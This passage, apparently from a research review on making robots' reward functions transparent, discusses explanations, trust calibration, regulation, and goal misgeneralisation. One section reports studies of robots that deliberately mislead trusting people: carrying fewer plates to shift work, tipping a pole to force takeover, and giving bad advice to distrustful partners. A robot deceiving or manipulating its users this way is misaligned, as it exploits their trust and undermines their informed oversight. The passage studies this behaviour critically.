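In the colour domain, distortion was not significantly linked to the quality of people's routes, even in the combined analysis (p = 0.12). Sanneman and colleagues suggest two reasons. Some participants found the best path by guessing, even when the explanation told them nothing. The heat map was also separate from the grid where they drew their route, so they had to translate one picture into the other. On the navigation grids, the explanation lay over the squares they had to cross. A robot's user might likewise learn more from costs drawn on a floor plan than from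 the same costs in a manual.

The method may also work better when the reward changes smoothly. In both domains, the link between distortion and feature ranking was stronger for such rewards, perhaps because neighbouring squares or similar colours then form natural groups. The exact calculations slow down considerably as the number of cases grows. Sanneman and colleagues expect faster approximations to help but did not test any on people.

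### Breaking the predicted reward into parts

A user who wants to know why a robot took a particular route may not need the whole reward function. Reward decomposition explains one decision at a time by showing which kinds of reward the robot expects from each option. Many reinforcement-learning agents estimate a quantity written Q(s, a), which is the total future reward they expect if they take action a in state s. With a decomposed reward, the agent learns a separate estimate for each type of reward, and the total is their sum:

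Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

In the lobby, the direct route scores −20 for time and −20 for people, while the 35-second detour scores −35 for time and 0 for people. If a display showed these numbers as bars, the user would see at once that the robot took the detour because of the people. But she could not read the weight from the bars, because a score of −20 for people could mean 5 seconds at a weight of 4 or 20 seconds at a weight of 1.

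The bars show the robot's own forecasts, so they also depend on its competence. If the robot fails to detect the people in the lobby, the bar for people will be 0, no matter how heavily the reward function penalises getting close to them.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested reward bars in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). They built a simple strategy game in which an agent controlled a tank and had to attack something in one of four areas. The agent gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when its allies came to harm. It had a separate neural network for each of six reward types, such as damage to an enemy fort or the destruction of a town.

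The 124 participants at Oregon State University had never taken an AI course, although 97 had played at least ten hours of strategy games. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted what the agent would attack and then saw what it did. The researchers divided them into four groups that saw no explanation, only reward bars, only saliency maps, or both. The saliency maps highlighted the objects that had most influenced each forecast.

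At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions. Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005).

When the researchers combined the groups, participants who had seen reward bars scored better on average than those who had not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). This suggests that the bars contributed to the improvement, but half of the conditions with bars also included saliency maps, so the comparison does not show that bars work alone.

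One participant who saw both explanations noticed that the agent had come to expect a benefit from being destroyed. As its health fell, it would be able to survive only by attacking allies, which was heavily penalized. So it attacked the largest and healthiest base, which would do it the most damage. Someone who saw only the attacks might have thought the agent was reckless. The participant could trace its behavior to the penalty, which an engineer could then reconsider.

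A longer account of the same experiment, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), was less encouraging. It reports that seeing both explanations took disproportionate mental effort, and that in some situations people who had seen both predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group. So an explanation can help people describe an agent without helping them predict what it will do. The researchers had deliberately left nothing out of the explanations, which may have made it hard for people to find the part that mattered for a particular decision.

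### Correcting one misunderstanding

A system can give a much shorter explanation if it knows what the person has misunderstood. *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019) presents a system for people and robots working on a shared task. The system assumes that someone who makes a bad move is planning well but has the wrong idea of the reward.

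In one of their examples, a grid has a reward of 10 in the top left corner and 100 in the top right. If a person heads for the top left, she probably doesn't know about the 100. The system reaches such conclusions in these steps:

1. The developer divides the task's reward function into components, such as the two rewards in the grid.
2. The system trains a policy for each combination of components that a person might know about.
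3. It compares the person's moves with these policies to estimate which components she knows.
4. It simulates what she will do next, then repeats the simulation with one missing component added. It does this for each missing component and picks the one that would improve her result most.
5. It tells her about that component if the expected benefit outweighs the cost of interrupting her.

In a test of the system, 26 people solved a colour version of sudoku together with a robot arm. Each row had to contain six different colours, and no block could touch another of the same colour, even diagonally. When a participant was about to place a block that would make the board impossible to complete, the robot warned them aloud. Ten participants heard only that the move would lead to failure. Another ten also heard which rule they would eventually break. The other six made no such mistakes.

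Eight of the ten games with an unexplained warning ended in failure, compared with two of the ten with an explanation. The researchers had not expected this difference and do not report a significance test for it, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.02. Participants also rated the robot as more helpful when it explained its warnings (p < 0.009). Several who heard only the warning said they hadn't believed it. Of the two who failed despite an explanation, one was too absorbed in the game to take in what the robot was saying, and the other had started to treat it as a competitor.

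The results support giving reasons, but they are weaker evidence that the system corrected anyone's understanding of the reward. Participants had learned both rules before the game and had shown they understood them by solving practice puzzles. Many of the mistakes may have come from not thinking far enough ahead, though the system assumes people plan well. One participant said the robot's help had taught them to consider later moves. Better planning may explain the result at least as well as a corrected belief about the reward.

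A person may also misunderstand how the world works. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, show that standard methods for learning rewards from human feedback can mistake such a false belief for a preference. A system that corrects users could make a similar error. Suppose building work has lengthened the lobby robot's detour to 60 seconds, and a user stands in its path. She may think the robot never drives through crowds, or she may not know the detour is longer. Telling her about the weights would help only in the first case.

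Tabrez and colleagues point out two other limits. Their system looks only for parts of the reward that a person has missed, so it cannot detect one that she has imagined, such as a penalty for driving in sunlight. The number of combinations also doubles with each reward component, so ten components would require 1,024 policies and 20 more than a million.

### What different audiences need to know

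Sanneman's thesis includes a framework for working out what information people need, based on their role and situation. It draws on situation awareness, a concept from human factors with three levels: noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. People who deal with the same robot need different explanations to reach the third level.

Developers need the complete reward function, including its units and any shaping terms, and the total scores for whole trips. A regular user may need only a few exchange rates and the situations most likely to surprise her. She can look up the rest if she has time.

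A bystander has only a few seconds to find out whether a delivery robot will stop or go around her. The robot could project its intended path onto the floor, which would help her predict its next move, though she would learn almost nothing about its reward function.

Investigators have time to study the details, but they need a record of what happened. If the lobby robot hits someone, its predicted rewards from the moment before the collision could help them tell whether the problem was with its aims or its competence. If the record shows 0 for people on the direct route, the robot probably failed to detect the person. If it shows −20 and the robot went ahead because the detour had a lower predicted reward, the developers should reconsider the weights. The record would need to include the version of the reward function in use, since an update might have changed it.

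IEEE 7001-2021, the engineering association IEEE's standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets separate requirements for users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For each group, it defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5. At level 3, a user can ask the system why it has just done something. At level 4, the user can also ask what it would do in a given situation, so the lobby robot's user could find out about the 60-second detour before the building work began.

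A developer can meet both levels by explaining the robot's behaviour without disclosing its features or weights. The standard is also voluntary. It has no start date, and it binds a company only if a law, a contract or the company itself adopts it.

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give instructions to deployers, the organisations or people who use the systems professionally. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, capabilities and limitations, and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. They must also help deployers interpret its output. A hospital could therefore learn what a high-risk care robot is for and how well it works without learning how the robot trades a patient's safety against her independence.

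Annex IV of the Act comes closer to requiring disclosure of a reward function. Providers' technical documentation must describe "what the system is designed to optimise for" and how relevant its different parameters are. But this documentation is for regulators and the bodies that assess the system, so the Act gives users no general right to see it.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU planned to introduce them in August 2026 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An amendment has moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Many robots will not count as high-risk even then. The Act also leaves cars largely to the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules, so a passenger in a self-driving car cannot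 rely on Article 13 for an explanation of how it drives.

Article 50 of the Act covers a wider group, people who interact directly with an AI system. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure these people know they are interacting with AI, unless it is obvious. A pedestrian can usually see that a delivery robot is a robot, and the article does not require anyone to tell her whether the robot will give way.

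## Whether transparency calibrates trust

A person who has learned a robot's priorities may predict it better and still trust it too much or too little. Reward transparency can prevent misuse and disuse only if better understanding leads people to rely on the robot where it works and step in where it doesn't. Few experiments have tested this directly. Most of the closest ones showed people how a robot behaves or why a machine makes mistakes, rather than describing a reward function.

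### Showing people the decisions that matter

Most of a robot's choices make little difference to the outcome. A self-driving car on an empty motorway can slow down slightly or drift a little to the left without harm, but it must brake if a car in front brakes hard. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call situations like the second one critical states. They propose showing users what a robot does in them, to help users decide whether to use the robot and when to take over.

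Their definition uses the robot's action values, Q(s, a), which are its forecasts of total future reward. A state is critical if:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

The first term is the value of the best action. The second is the average value of all available actions, which the robot could expect if it picked its next action at random. The researchers set the threshold t.

The delivery robot in the lobby, which receives a penalty of w = 4 for each second it is close to people, is an example of this. The values for the child are invented.

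| Situation | Best action | Other action | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty lobby, 35-second detour | Go direct, −20 | Detour, −35 | 7.5 |
| People in lobby, 35-second detour | Detour, −35 | Go direct, −40 | 2.5 |
| People in lobby, 60-second detour | Go direct, −40 | Detour, −60 | 10 |
| Child runs in front of the robot | Brake, −25 | Drive on, −1,025 | 500 |

With a threshold of 50, only the state with the child is critical. The 35-second detour around people is one of the best scenes for teaching a user the value of w, but it is the least critical in the table. Critical states mainly show whether the robot has learned to avoid disasters. Almost any sensible weights would favour avoiding them, so users learn more from these states about the robot's competence than about its aims.

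The action values are the robot's own estimates, so its critical states will not include a danger it has not learned about. If the lobby robot values braking at −25 and driving on at −30, braking is only 2.5 above the average, and the situation with the child does not appear among the critical states. A user has to notice that it is missing from them.

Huang and colleagues give the example of a car whose critical states are a red light, a pedestrian on a crossing and an empty crossing. One person declines to ride because the car has no reason to stop at an empty crossing. Another accepts, but prepares to take over if someone crosses the road elsewhere, since none of the critical states included that.

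When only the policy is available, the researchers use its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices over the possible actions. Low entropy means the robot strongly prefers a few actions, so the state is critical. This method requires a robot that learned to act as randomly as it could without losing much reward. A robot trained in the usual way might have one fixed action for every state, so every state would look critical.

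### Two tests of critical states

Huang and colleagues first tested how people respond to mistakes, using the video game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. They recruited 72 people online and showed most of them critical states with at most one kind of mistake. A comparison group learned only that the robot won 95% of its games. Everyone then looked at six moments from the game and said whether they would take control. Two of these moments were critical because the ball had almost reached the robot's paddle.

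Participants who saw the robot make a wrong move trusted it less, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help than those who saw only correct moves (p < 0.0001 for each). Neither a missing critical state nor an unnecessary one significantly lowered ratings. Participants noticed wrong moves more readily than missing states, which is a problem for a method that relies on users to spot what a robot has failed to learn.

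Almost half of the people who had seen the robot act correctly in similar moments still said they would take control. This looks like undertrust, although intervening carried no penalty and some people may prefer to hit the ball themselves.

The second study used two neural-network policies for steering a simulated car on a motorway. Policy A had trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed once every 700 time steps on average. Policy B had trained for 3,000 rounds and crashed once every 640. Many of the crashes were unavoidable because the car could steer but not brake. The crash rates alone gave little reason to prefer A, but B failed in a few simple traffic situations that A could handle.

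Each of the 60 participants saw both policies. One group saw ten critical states for each policy, another watched a minute of driving, and the rest saw how the car acted in randomly chosen states. The researchers clustered the most critical 10% of states by similarity and took one from each cluster, to avoid showing ten near-identical scenes. Participants then saw nine new scenes, seven of them critical, and rated how likely they would be to take control.

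Only participants who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy (p = 0.001). Their general trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two policies, but they agreed more with A's critical states than with B's (p = 0.01). They therefore seem to have noticed B's odd priorities, such as treating harmless moments as urgent.

This is encouraging evidence that examples can improve calibration, with two reservations. Participants rated what they would do in still pictures rather than actually taking control. Those who saw critical states were also less inclined than the other groups to take control from either policy. Since B failed in some of the test scenes, seeing its critical states may have discouraged necessary interventions. The main analysis combined all seven critical scenes, so it does not show whether people would have stepped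 in at the right ones.

### Explanations that raise trust regardless

An explanation can increase trust in a machine that doesn't deserve it. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, had people look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of military training grounds, with help from an automated aid. Participants trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had learned why the aid might err. Knowing why made them trust the aid and rely on it more, even when it did not merit their trust.

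Knowing why an aid makes mistakes should help people decide when to ignore it, but it can also make the mistakes seem excusable. If a robot's owner learns that it hit a trolley because sunlight had blinded its camera, she might keep it away from the window, or she might feel reassured and let it carry on. The explanation justifies more trust only if she does something about the sunlight.

An explanation based on the reward function carries the same risk. The receptionist who learns why the lobby robot drove through the crowd can reasonably stop thinking it is broken, but the explanation is not evidence that the robot can steer safely between people.

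Developers might try to prevent this by describing the machine's weaknesses. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested such a warning on 418 people in the UK. Participants assessed an AI system rather than a robot. The system estimated from pictures how likely skin lesions were to be melanoma, a skin cancer. For each of 15 cases, participants saw the estimate, a score for its reliability and a map of the parts of the picture that had influenced it.

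Before starting, some participants received little information about the system's performance. Others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction. The researchers compared participants' ratings with six measures of the system's performance, including its accuracy on the cases they had seen.

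| Rating | Comparisons in which the warning made a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Trust in individual predictions | 3 of 6 |
| Estimated accuracy of individual predictions | 4 of 6 |
| General trust in the system | 0 of 6 |

The table shows results relative to the group that received little information, adjusted for differences such as people's general tendency to trust AI. Whether people saw confident or unconfident examples made no difference. Ventura and colleagues also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but their models of change over time did not produce reliable estimates. Participants never found out which predictions were correct, so they had little to learn from. People who use a robot often do get such feedback, because they can see, for example, whether it dropped the parcel.

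The set of cases a participant received explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust in individual predictions matched the system's performance. The warnings and examples added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than advance information. But the sets could explain much of the variation even if participants had ignored them. Suppose everyone rates their trust at 70%, whatever they see. If the system is right in 70% of one set and 90% of another, the first group is perfectly calibrated and the second is off by 20 points. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

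### What a test of calibration must measure

A trust rating often summarises a person's attitude to a whole system, whereas reliance is a decision about one situation. A passenger may trust a car in general and still take over near a school. If she learns something worrying, she may rate her trust slightly lower but keep using the car because her trust is still above the level at which she would stop. Trust also only partly determines reliance, as Lee and See point out. People may take control because they are bored or want to practise.

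Some of the gap between ratings and behaviour comes from the survey questions. Ventura and colleagues asked participants for separate ratings of their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. The three ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, so people may not have distinguished between the ideas. Likewise, when participants in a robot study answer "Do you trust it?", some may be guessing the robot's success rate and others reporting how they feel about its manner.

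Measuring behaviour is better, but the total amount of reliance doesn't show whether trust is calibrated. Sanneman and Shah mention compliance, the number of a person's decisions that match the robot's, as one possible measure, but a person who always follows the robot, even when it is wrong, gets a perfect score.

A count of mistakes leaves out how serious each one is. In an invented example, a car drives through 100 scenes and can handle 80 of them. In each scene, passengers decide whether to take over. The penalty is 1 for a needless takeover and 9 for failing to take over when the car needs help.

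| Passengers | Needless takeovers, of 80 | Missed failures, of 20 | Total takeovers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 | 10 | 50 | 130 |
| Reassuring explanation | 16 | 16 | 20 | 160 |
| Informative explanation | 16 | 4 | 32 | 52 |

Passengers who received the reassuring explanation are worse off than those who received none, but an experimenter who counted only takeovers would miss this. Both explanations reduce the number of takeovers, so the experimenter would conclude that both had increased trust and that the reassuring one had worked better. To detect the problem, the experimenter has to include scenes the car cannot handle, know which ones they are, and record the two kinds of mistake separately.

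Dzindolet and colleagues used a similar separation in their 2001 report on earlier versions of the soldier task. They measured misuse as how often people were wrong when the aid was wrong, and disuse as how often people were wrong when it was right. When participants saw the aid's answer before giving their own, the misuse rate was 27% and the disuse rate was 13%, and the researchers concluded that misuse was the greater problem.

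To interpret those rates fairly, we also need to know how well people do without the aid and whether they could have told when it was wrong. Anyone who pays attention to an aid will make more mistakes when it is wrong, even if using it is sensible. Suppose a person working alone is right 70% of the time and her aid is right 90% of the time. If she always follows it, she is wrong exactly when it is wrong. By this measure she misuses it as badly as possible, but she has cut her errors from 30% to 10%.

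The timing of the advice matters too. In other experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, participants gave their own answers before seeing the aid's, then chose whether a reward of up to ten cafeteria coupons would depend on their answers or the aid's. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81% chose their own. The same task could thus produce misuse or disuse, so researchers who test an explanation in only one arrangement may find an effect that would not hold in another.

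Trust also changes during use. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) reports two driving-simulator experiments that measured trust repeatedly during an automated drive, which could include a request to take over or a malfunction. Repeated measurements can show whether an explanation stops trust from collapsing after one fault. To judge whether preventing that collapse is good, a researcher also needs to know how likely the fault is to recur.

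None of the experiments described so far in this section gave people a reward function and then measured whether they relied on a robot in the right situations. Such a test could compare four groups, given a description of the robot's priorities, information on its competence, both, or neither. It would need some scenes where the robot fails because of its reward weights and others where it fails because of its sensors. If the description helped only in the scenes with weight failures, that would fit the distinction between aims and competence. The description would have done harm if it made people less watchful in the scenes with sensor failures.

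### People who exploit a robot that gives way

Even if transparency calibrates trust perfectly, the robot's owner may not welcome the result. Adam Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) makes this point about self-driving cars by treating road crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way. Pedestrians now hold back partly because a driver may not stop. If they know that automated cars always stop, they can cross whenever they like, and the cars may move slowly through busy streets.

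In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) observed something similar among drivers. Thirty people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated car while an automated car tried to merge into their lane. Each person went through 20 merges with each of three versions of the automated car. The transparent version acted predictably and signalled that it would give way. The unpredictable version kept drivers uncertain and tended to claim the lane. The switching version became unpredictable if it succeeded in fewer than 60% of its recent merges, or if it estimated that the driver expected it to yield.

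Drivers got furthest along the lane against the transparent car, and they pushed ahead more with each merge. The switching car held them back significantly more than the transparent car did (p < 0.01), but not significantly more or less than the unpredictable car. People still liked the transparent car best.

| Median rating, from 1 to 7 | Transparent | Switching | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
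| Trust that the car would behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The experiment supports the claim that people exploit a car they know will give way, but not that they would exploit any car they understand, because the transparent car was both predictable and accommodating. Mun and colleagues argue that predictability is the cause, since a predictable but assertive car did no better than the transparent one in simulation. However, they programmed the simulated drivers to turn aggressive once they had been certain for several steps how the car would act, whether or not they expected it to give way. A real driver who is sure that a car will not give way has little reason to push in front of it. The researchers did not test the assertive car on people.

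If the car's behavior is the cause, its developers can change the reward function instead of hiding it. They might let the car take its turn after a reasonable wait, and tell other drivers that it will. Secrecy probably wouldn't last anyway, since drivers in the experiment learned to take advantage of the car within 20 merges. Unpredictability also makes it harder for people to avoid a collision, so the low trust in the unpredictable car may have been well calibrated.

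Pedestrians who exploit a cautious car can easily overtrust it. Suppose a pedestrian who steps out gains 1 unit of utility if the car stops and loses 1,000 if it doesn't. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below 1 in 1,001. If she knows that its reward function heavily penalises collisions, she can infer that it will try to stop, but she also needs to know that it has seen her and has room to brake. A public description of the car's priorities should therefore include its stopping distance and the conditions in which it may miss a pedestrian.

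Pedestrians also benefit from being able to cross safely. A street where cars reliably give way may be slow for passengers but pleasant for people on foot. Whether giving way so reliably is a fault in the car depends on whose time its reward function should count.

### Robots that mislead people who trust them

People who infer a robot's aims from its behaviour usually assume that it is simply pursuing those aims. A robot that accounts for this assumption can act in ways that mislead them about its aims. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) illustrates the problem with a person and a robot setting a table.

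In each of two rounds, either the robot or the person, but not both, can carry up to two plates. Each plate on the table at the end adds 1 to both the robot's reward and the person's. Carrying u plates in a round lowers the carrier's reward by 0.2u² for the robot and 0.25u² for the person.

| Robot's behaviour | Plates from the robot | Plates from the person | Robot's total | Person's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
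| Acts as if the person knows its costs | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 | 4 |
| Takes advantage of her trust | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

The person knows that carrying a second plate adds 1 to the robot's reward but quadruples its cost. A straightforward robot would stop at one plate only if its cost weight were at least 1/3. When the robot brings only one, she concludes that carrying is hard for it and fetches two herself. The robot gains 0.4, she loses 2, and the table ends up with one fewer plate.

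A suspicious person can sometimes avoid this. If she thinks beforehand that the robot's costs are probably low, the robot cannot convince her otherwise by carrying a single plate, and its best choice is to carry all four. But if she considers a wide range of costs equally likely, the robot can still get her to carry plates even when she knows it may be trying to influence her.

Losey and Sadigh then tested a misleading robot on ten people, who used a keyboard to keep a simulated pole balanced on a cart. One version always helped. The other was rewarded for getting people involved as well as for keeping the pole upright, so it sometimes tipped the pole at the start to make them take over. People made more effort with the tipping robot (p < 0.001), but the pole stayed upright less of the time.

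On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their understanding of the robot's objective at 5.05 when it tipped the pole and 5.45 when it helped, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.38). But they were much less likely to think that the tipping robot shared their objective of keeping the pole upright (3.45 against 5.60, p < 0.001). Participants felt they understood the tipping robot's aims even though they had misjudged one of them.

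The size of the mistake is uncertain because the tipping robot did have an extra aim, so anyone who said that its objective differed from their own was partly right. With only ten participants, the study could also have missed a real difference in how well people felt they understood the two versions. Still, as in the closed-loop teaching study, people's ratings of their own understanding did not reliably reflect what they had understood.

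Reward transparency can defend against this kind of manipulation. If the person setting the table knew that the robot's cost weight was 0.2, the robot would not mislead her by bringing one plate. But she would have to learn the weight from an honest source other than the robot's behaviour. A complete description of the reward function for the robot with the pole would also have to mention the reward for involvement, which a company might prefer to leave out.

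Losey and Sadigh see useful applications for misleading robots. During rehabilitation, a robot that helps too much can make patients passive, so one that holds back might serve them better. In a simulation where a person and a robot pushed a table, both did better when the robot misled the person. A patient could agree to this in advance without knowing when the robot would hold back.

A robot can also mislead people through its advice. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a robot that searched buildings for threats and recommended whether its human partner should wear protective gear. The robot was rewarded for finishing quickly and keeping the partner unharmed. If it assumed that people who distrusted it would do the opposite of what it recommended, it deliberately gave bad advice when trust was low. This would not work on a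 partner who simply ignored its advice.

Guo and colleagues corrected the behaviour by adding a reward for gaining trust, which was largest early in the mission. In the simulation, the robot's partner trusted it more whenever its advice turned out to be right, so it could earn this reward only by giving good advice. Real people may also trust a robot more because it is friendly or explains itself well. A robot rewarded for gaining trust could then learn to gain it in these ways, and would have no incentive to correct someone who trusted it too much. Rewarding a match between trust and performance would be safer, if the robot could measure both.

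### Robots that adopt the user's priorities

A user who understands a robot's reward function but dislikes its trade-offs might trust the robot more if it changed its weights to match hers. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*.

In their experiment, 24 students searched 40 simulated sites for threats. At each site, a robot recommended whether to send in an armoured vehicle first, which took about 15 seconds but protected the searcher from harm. The robot's reward function therefore had two weighted features, health and time. Each student completed three missions, each with a different version of the robot, without knowing which was which. The first version assumed that the student shared its weights. The second inferred the student's weights from their choices and used them to predict the student's behaviour, but based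 its recommendations on its own weights. The third adopted the student's weights.

| Measure | Assumes shared weights | Infers but keeps its own | Adopts the student's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Students trusted the adapting robot significantly more than either of the others and followed its recommendations more often. They also felt they performed better with it, but their measured performance did not differ significantly, even though the researchers scored each mission by the student's own priorities. Bhat and colleagues suggest that students had enough information to make good decisions whatever the robot recommended. If so, the adapting robot's advice mostly matched what they would have done anyway.

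The student had good reason to trust the adapting robot's aims more, since its recommendations now served the student's priorities. But the student would be wrong to take agreement as evidence of competence, because all three versions had the same information about threats and the adapting robot was no better at detecting them. The researchers did not test whether people could work well with a robot if they knew how its weights differed from their own. A student who knew that the robot gave little weight to health could have discounted its riskier recommendations.

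*Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues, 2023) compared the effects of a robot following people's preferences and explaining its behaviour. The 26 participants told a robot how to move around a grid, for instance by passing obstacles clockwise. Some versions of the robot followed the instruction when doing so was safe and did not lower the expected reward, and some explained their choices. Participants found it easier to understand why the robot moved as it did when it only followed their preferences than when it only explained itself (p = 0.017). They also rated a robot that did both as more predictable than one that only explained itself (p = 0.002).

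A robot that moves as its user asked needs less explanation, because she already knows her preference. But Angelopoulos and colleagues relied on ratings and did not test whether people could predict the robot's next move. They also did not compare people's trust with the robot's reliability.

Adopting the user's priorities can even reduce trust. In simulations, Bhat and colleagues found that a very cautious robot could end up with little trust from an equally cautious person, because the simulated person judged each recommendation by what happened afterwards. Suppose, in their formula, that both give health a weight of 0.95 and time a weight of 0.05, and a site has a 10% chance of containing a threat. Sending the armoured vehicle carries a penalty of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Going in without it carries a penalty of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 if there is a threat, or 0.95 on average. The robot correctly recommends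 the vehicle, but nine times out of ten there is no threat, and the person concludes that the robot wasted her time.

Knowing the weights and the chance of a threat could help her see that the recommendation was right given what was known at the time. The robot could also gain her trust by taking more risks than she wants, so that it seems less cautious, but it would then serve her less well. Bhat and colleagues suggest a compromise between the robot's priorities and the user's, partly because a person's own priorities may not suit the task. For example, a team leader who always puts speed first could get someone hurt, and a robot that copied the leader's weights would add to the danger.

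## When the reward function does not explain the behaviour

A person can know a robot's reward function exactly and still predict its behaviour wrongly, because the robot's policy, sensors or motors may lead it away from the action with the highest reward. Many new household robots learned mainly by copying people, so there may not even be a reward function for the chores they do.

### Planning, perception and physical limits

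When a group of people is standing in the lobby, the w = 4 delivery robot should take the 35-second detour, because it scores −35 and the direct route scores −40. Suppose a user who knows the weights, routes and times predicts the detour, but the robot drives through the group instead.

One possible cause is imperfect optimisation. If the robot took the detour only a few times in training, and a slow lift delayed it each time, it may estimate the detour's score at −45. It then picks the direct route, although a better-trained robot with the same reward function would not.

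A perception error could have the same effect. A camera that misses seated people might detect someone nearby for only 2 of the 5 seconds. The robot would then score the direct route at −28 and choose it.

The robot may also choose the detour but be physically unable to complete it. If its motor can't push a heavy parcel up a ramp, for instance, the robot turns back through the lobby. Figure, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots, lists a speed of 1.2 metres per second, a payload of 20 kg and a running time of five hours for its Figure 03. That robot would need 10 seconds to cross a 12-metre hall, however much weight its reward function gave to saving time. Robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

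In all three cases, an onlooker who saw the robot among the people might conclude that w was below 3. The developers would have to improve the training, the camera or the motor, and changing the weights might only hide the fault.

Real failures are often just as hard to interpret. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes failures from published robot tests. One robot grasped a can of soup and then halted before putting it in the refrigerator. Another reached for the wrong object instead of a bottle of tea, and a third could not push down a toaster's lever. The researchers deliberately described only what physically happened, not why. The toaster failure looks like a lack of strength, but the robot may have misjudged where the lever was.

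### Learning the wrong goal from a correct reward

In goal misgeneralisation, a robot learns to pursue something that accompanied the reward in training, and keeps pursuing it when it no longer accompanies the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it earned reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

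The reward function was correct, so this case differs from those in which a badly specified reward misleads developers. The agent also kept its skills. Someone who knew the reward function would have wrongly expected the agent to head for the coin, while someone who had only watched it run to the right might have predicted the new behaviour correctly.

The same could happen to a delivery robot that is rewarded for handing a parcel to the right person. If recipients always waited at the front desk during training, "find the recipient" and "go to the front desk" would have earned the same reward. In a building where the recipient waits upstairs, a robot that had learned the second rule would navigate skilfully to the front desk and stop there. Even a thousand successful deliveries in the training buildings would not show its developers which rule it had learned.

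Here several policies fit the same correct reward function, much as several reward functions fitted the same demonstrations in the example of the car and the dogs. Developers can look for the problem by separating the goal from whatever accompanied it, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin, but they first have to work out what to separate it from.

Shah and colleagues (2022) reported another case, in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, it learned to follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner and lost reward. Both experiments took place in simulated worlds, so they show that goal misgeneralisation can happen but not how often it affects physical robots.

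Goal misgeneralisation is a particular problem for reward transparency because it concerns the robot's aims, which the reward function is supposed to reveal. Users can learn from the reward function what the developers rewarded in training, but someone has to test the robot to find out what it learned from those rewards.

### How robot foundation models learn

A robot foundation model is a model that lets a robot attempt many physical tasks on request. It typically takes images from the robot's cameras and an instruction in words, and produces movements. Epoch AI describes such models as the default approach for robots that handle objects.

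Developers train them largely by imitation. Each training example pairs a situation and an instruction with what a person did. In the simplest version, training adjusts the policy to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −average of log π(a | s, instruction)

Here π(a | s, instruction) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action a in situation s. A policy that gives every recorded action a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.8 reduces the loss to 0.22. The loss measures only how closely the policy matches the recordings. Although minimising it resembles maximising a reward, it contains no weights for speed, tidiness or safety.

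Suppose 70% of the people in the recordings fold a towel in half and 30% fold it in thirds. The policy reaches the lowest loss by giving the two methods probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the robot folds a towel in thirds, it has not weighed one method against the other. The people had their reasons, perhaps the depth of their shelves, but the robot copied only the folding. A researcher could later use inverse reinforcement learning to fit a reward function to the robot's behaviour. That function would summarise what the robot had done so far, but the robot might still depart from it in a new kitchen.

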